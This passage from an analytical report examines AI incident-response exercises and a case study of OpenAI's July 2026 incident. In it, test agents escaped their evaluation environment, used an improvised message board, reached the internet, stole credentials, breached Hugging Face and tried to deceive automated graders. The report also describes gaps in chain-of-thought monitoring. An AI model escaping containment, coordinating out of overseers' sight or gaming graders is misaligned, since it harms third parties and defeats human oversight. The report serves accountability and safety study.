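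CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but it is unclear whether companies still use it in late 2026. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) describes the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts. A week later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussions of the government's new AI task force, and that experts feared the group would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The most valuable product of the 2024 exercises was probably the contacts that officials and companies made, which lose their value when the people involved change jobs.

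CISA still does some work in this area. In October 2026, it and two other agencies issued voluntary guidance in which they urged developers to write shutdown policies and involve executives in decisions to pause (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

### RAND's exercises with European governments

More is publicly known about how governments fared in their own rehearsals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research organisation RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played members of a Cabinet facing a crisis that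 unfolded in two turns.

In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the officials' own government had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset. The government could still put pressure on the company, however. In the second turn, a competitor appeared with the same capabilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone could download, and the officials lost that leverage.

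Shamir and colleagues refer to six issues that dominated the discussions, though they list seven:

- when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis
- how to confront a company that the state has promoted
- how to manage a risk that nobody can measure reliably
- how to prevent misuse of an open-weight model
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to turn the crisis into lasting institutional improvements
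- whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries

Without agreed thresholds, officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They had to rely on the developer to judge how dangerous the model was. International talks moved too slowly to help during the crisis. Participants found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or silence.

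Some of these results follow from the exercise's design. Officials were bound to discuss national champions after RAND gave them one, and an open-weight competitor was bound to reduce their leverage. Their difficulty with thresholds is more informative because nothing in the scenario forced it. It also fits O'Brien and colleagues' advice to developers about triggers. A developer and a government that each have triggers may still disagree about when to act, so comparing their triggers in advance would help.

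The exercises tested only the government's side of the response. The officials needed information from a developer, but the exercises did not test how quickly a real one would provide it. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and procurement to get better access to such information. In the exercise, that might have worked on the maker of FlowGPT, which took public money, but it would have little effect on a foreign competitor that had already published its weights.

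### What developers say about their own exercises

Developers have disclosed very little about their rehearsals. The most detailed recent account is *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article from 9 October. Curi reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for the public and political backlash that would follow an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

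The planning includes working through worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing at the moment, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. They assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down. Preparing for this may be sensible for the companies, and legislators who understand the technology might make better decisions in a crisis. But this preparation would not help an engineer contain an incident or warn a hospital that its service was about to stop.

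Developers may rehearse more than the political response to an incident. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company holds preparedness exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". These may well cover containment and may be separate from the planning for Congress. The word "discuss" suggests tabletop exercises more than live drills, though one sentence from a spokesperson is weak evidence either way. OpenAI did not say which teams take part, how often they meet, or what they have changed as a result. Anthropic, which had promised specific exercises in its 2024 policy, declined to comment.

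### From a good exercise to a good response

Even a detailed account of a successful exercise would leave doubt about how the developer would handle a real incident. Participants know that no one will be hurt and no revenue will be lost, so an executive may take five minutes to approve a shutdown that would take five hours to approve in reality. Participants have also usually cleared their schedules, whereas a real incident could happen at 4 a.m. on a holiday, when different people are at work or nobody is.

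The choice of scenario matters as much. Organisers tend to write incidents that their plan covers, and a company that rehearses its response to the theft of its weights every year may become good at handling that and little else. The NRC's objection to recently used scenarios addresses part of the problem. A developer could go further by having outsiders write the scenario and keep it secret until the day of the exercise. Some scenarios should be ones the plan does not cover.

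Published results are also biased, because companies choose which ones to release and have little reason to advertise an exercise that went badly. But an exercise that exposes no weaknesses may have been too easy. A report that lists several failures and when the company fixed each one would be better evidence of preparedness than an announcement that everything went well.

One success is also weak evidence that a tool is reliable. The NRC tells its inspectors that a single good performance, perhaps by one well-drilled team, does not necessarily show that a problem is solved. A shutdown command that fails on one attempt in ten would still pass a single test 90% of the time. Its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. A developer would need more than half a century to run 29 tests at one every two years, but only about a month if it ran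 an automatic test every night on a spare copy of the model.

Developers should test their tools often and automatically, and save large exercises for questions of judgement and coordination. Even nightly tests would miss some faults. A command that reliably stops an idle copy of a model may fail on one that is serving millions of customers or whose controls an intruder has changed.

It is hard to show that exercises improve responses to real incidents, and hospitals and disaster agencies face the same difficulty with their own drills. A questionnaire at the end of the day measures how confident participants feel, and confidence can rise without skill improving. Comparing organisations that drill often with those that don't is also misleading if the ones that drill often have better managers and more money, because they would probably have coped better anyway. A fairer comparison would follow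 similar teams, some rehearsed and some not, through real emergencies of the same kind, but major emergencies are too rare and varied to provide many such comparisons.

Developers often handle minor incidents, for example by suspending an abusive account or withdrawing a faulty update, which gives them evidence that nuclear plants mostly lack. A developer could record how long each step takes in these cases and compare the times with those from its exercises. If staff reach a decision-maker in ten minutes during a rehearsal but take two hours on an ordinary weekend, the company should plan for a two-hour delay.

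## How OpenAI responded to its July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part. For most of the incident, OpenAI's staff did not know it was happening, so no exercise could fully have reproduced the conditions.

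OpenAI gave its account in a technical report on 26 August, the source of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that the report mentions |
| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
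| Sunday 5 July | After an outage, staff found that an internal server had been compromised | Rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face was at its height | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| Sunday 19 July | A tool flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | Began stopping the evaluation the same day |
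| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Discovered its own role and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Published a statement |

All three alerts came on a weekend. The 19 July alert arrived shortly after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. OpenAI does not say that weekend staffing played a part, and the timing may be a coincidence.

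### Warnings that did not reach the leaders

Accounts of the May observation differ. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that OpenAI teams failed to raise the alarm. The technical report is less definite and does not say whom the internal team told. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, mentions the observation while admitting to weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings, so The Stack's version is probably right.

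The staff who handled the June alert found that agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks on their own, were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network.

Eight days later, the people leading the response to the outage knew that the same server had an unauthorised user and that someone or something had gained administrator control. They knew enough about the fault to have it repaired and to report it to the software's maker on 6 July. But OpenAI says they did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the problem as a compromised server, and rebuilding it unintentionally erased the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

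Two groups inside OpenAI had therefore seen the agents communicating before the leaders made their decisions on 5 and 6 July. To avoid this failure, OpenAI needed a rule, rather than better sensors, requiring staff to report to a named person any sign of a model evading its restrictions, whether they found it in research or in security work.

A tabletop exercise might have exposed the gap with little effort. A facilitator could have told a researcher and an on-call security engineer that agents in separate tests were leaving each other notes, then asked each whom they would call.

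### The decision to let the evaluation run

It is unclear who made the decision on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff "determined" that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says they "advised" this, which leaves open whether they could have stopped it themselves or only made a recommendation to the researchers running it. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons.

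Stopping the internal evaluation would have cost little, since no customers would have lost service. If a pause cost $100,000 in research time and prevented a $50 million escape (both figures are invented), it would be worthwhile if the chance of an escape was above 0.2%. Staff had just found agents using a server to get around the network, so they had reason to think the chance was higher.

A pause might not have been enough, however. OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations were interrupted in early July, and the agents escaped again after the evaluations restarted. The decision to restart was therefore as important as the decision not to stop. O'Brien and colleagues recommended a very high bar for bringing back a dangerous model, but this work resumed before the people leading the response understood what the agents had been doing.

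### Two weeks without an alert

OpenAI reports no alert between 5 and 19 July. During this period, better monitoring would have helped more than a better response plan. The company already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

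OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the team would still have had to act on the alert to stop them. The estimate may be optimistic, because investigators used hindsight to improve the monitors for their review, and OpenAI does not say how much of that improvement is in the version it now runs.

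Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, and many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons that outside investigators could not establish. OpenAI's response did not end the intrusion, but the shutdown on 19 July still mattered because agents were by then breaking into more of OpenAI's own network.

Containment continued after the first stop order. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the prototype's family of models had been shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. A shutdown drill that began by asking staff to list every running copy of a model might have revealed this weakness earlier.

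### Telling Hugging Face

Hugging Face had just disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent when OpenAI contacted it on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Some OpenAI staff had seen OpenAI's own agents evade restrictions, but the technical report gives no sign that anyone asked whether the intruder might be one of its models. A response plan could require that check whenever another organisation reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent.

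OpenAI connected its incident to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its likely role the same day. This helped explain the attack but came too late to help contain it, because the intrusion had peaked a week earlier. Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI told it, according to The Decoder.

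In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI claimed it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The technical report supports an account between these two, in which OpenAI's own alert started the investigation and Hugging Face's evidence helped establish what the agents had done.

On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details of the hack for others to study, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

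### Pauses and reforms

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted on the blog thezvi, reported that training of the next model, Astra, stopped for two weeks. A larger training run was still on hold in late August. The incident was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

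OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It is now centralising its response process and adding a protocol for misalignment incidents. The protocol will set triggers by severity, specify which teams must respond, and clarify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues said a plan should settle most of these matters. OpenAI's promise to clarify them suggests that its existing plan was vague about them.

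The most concrete change is that responders who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had this rule applied to the June alert, staff would have had to justify continuing, which their own findings would have made difficult.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further changes on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), work now pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet. A system called Control Room can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. However, the main problem in the summer was that nobody gave that instruction in June, not that the systems were slow.

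OpenAI's response to a September incident is better evidence of change. A research model had found a mistake in how a system was set up and used it to get some access to the internet. OpenAI's monitors caught this, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In June, staff had let work continue after a comparable warning. However, the September incident also shows that OpenAI had not fully solved the containment problem, and the public account of it comes from the company.

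Two other developments make it harder to tell who is now in charge. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. Employees can now flag incidents for public disclosure, but disagreements go to the company's own Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI still decides what outsiders learn.

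### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two days initially planned. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, relying heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

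The researchers took no payment, though they accepted roughly $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers.

The scope is a bigger limitation. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on the last week of it. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation and its planned reforms. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

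Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot confirm why staff let the evaluation continue in June or what leaders knew in July. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The admissions about May and June are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but it is harder to assess what OpenAI may have left out.

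The incident shows that a developer with a response plan, on-call staff and working alerts can still miss the importance of what its own people have seen. Because this is only one incident, even a complete account could not establish how often this happens, whether other developers would do better, or whether a drill would have changed the June decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, so escapes are not unique to OpenAI. Comparing the three companies' responses would require equally detailed timelines from Anthropic and Meta.

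### Whether OpenAI had to report

California's SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The reporting duty can cover internal use, so the prototype's unreleased status did not by itself exempt the incident.

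The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that the agents tried to deceive the automated graders of their tests, but it found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. That supports Snow's reading, though a stricter official might have decided that deceiving a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer.

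OpenAI's obligations in the EU are less clear. The AI Act's duties apply to providers that put general-purpose models on the European market, and OpenAI never released the prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product, and the EU's code of practice covers a model's whole life cycle. If GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the intrusion counted as a serious security breach under the code, the five-day limit would have run from 20 July to 25 July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the AI Act, relies on legal thresholds for computing power, so the amount of computing power used to train the prototype could also matter.

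OpenAI does not mention notifying any government authority in its July statement or its technical report, though it may have done so privately. Officials could read the public statement from 21 July. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August asking for details, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

### Negligence or hindsight

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state also alleges more than 80 escapes, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports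 that it accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations. OpenAI had said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. That statement and the allegation of more than 80 escapes could both be true if most of the escapes were minor.

The state still has to prove these allegations. The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which shows that a developer can face legal action over an incident it had no duty to report under SB 53.

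OpenAI says in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its blog post of the same day uses "should" instead of "could". "Should" is closer to an admission, and the timeline supports it. By early July, some staff knew that agents had reached the internet and were exchanging messages, so a further escape was foreseeable even if its target was not.

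There is strong evidence that OpenAI missed warnings, but weaker evidence that it ignored them, which would mean someone understood the danger and carried on anyway. The June decision comes closest to that, and a court would probably want to know what the on-call staff understood at the time and what their instructions were.

### Faster withdrawals of public models

In July 2026, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first order to stop the evaluation. Developers have acted much faster when a public model misbehaved. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew the public version of Galactica after three days in 2022. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back on 28 April, after users complained that the model flattered them.

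The main difference is probably that thousands of people could see the public models fail and complain. The July agents had no customers, so OpenAI depended on its own staff and tools to notice the problem. Once it started to investigate the alert of 19 July, it acted within hours, faster than any of the three public withdrawals if those are timed from release. The companies could also withdraw the public models without first working out what the models had done, and OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o to return to.

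One thing the GPT-4o case has in common with the later incident is that people working for OpenAI noticed something wrong before outsiders did, and the work went ahead. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had said the model seemed "slightly off", according to Roth in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. A developer could look for this weakness by sampling past staff warnings and counting how many reached someone with the authority to stop the work.
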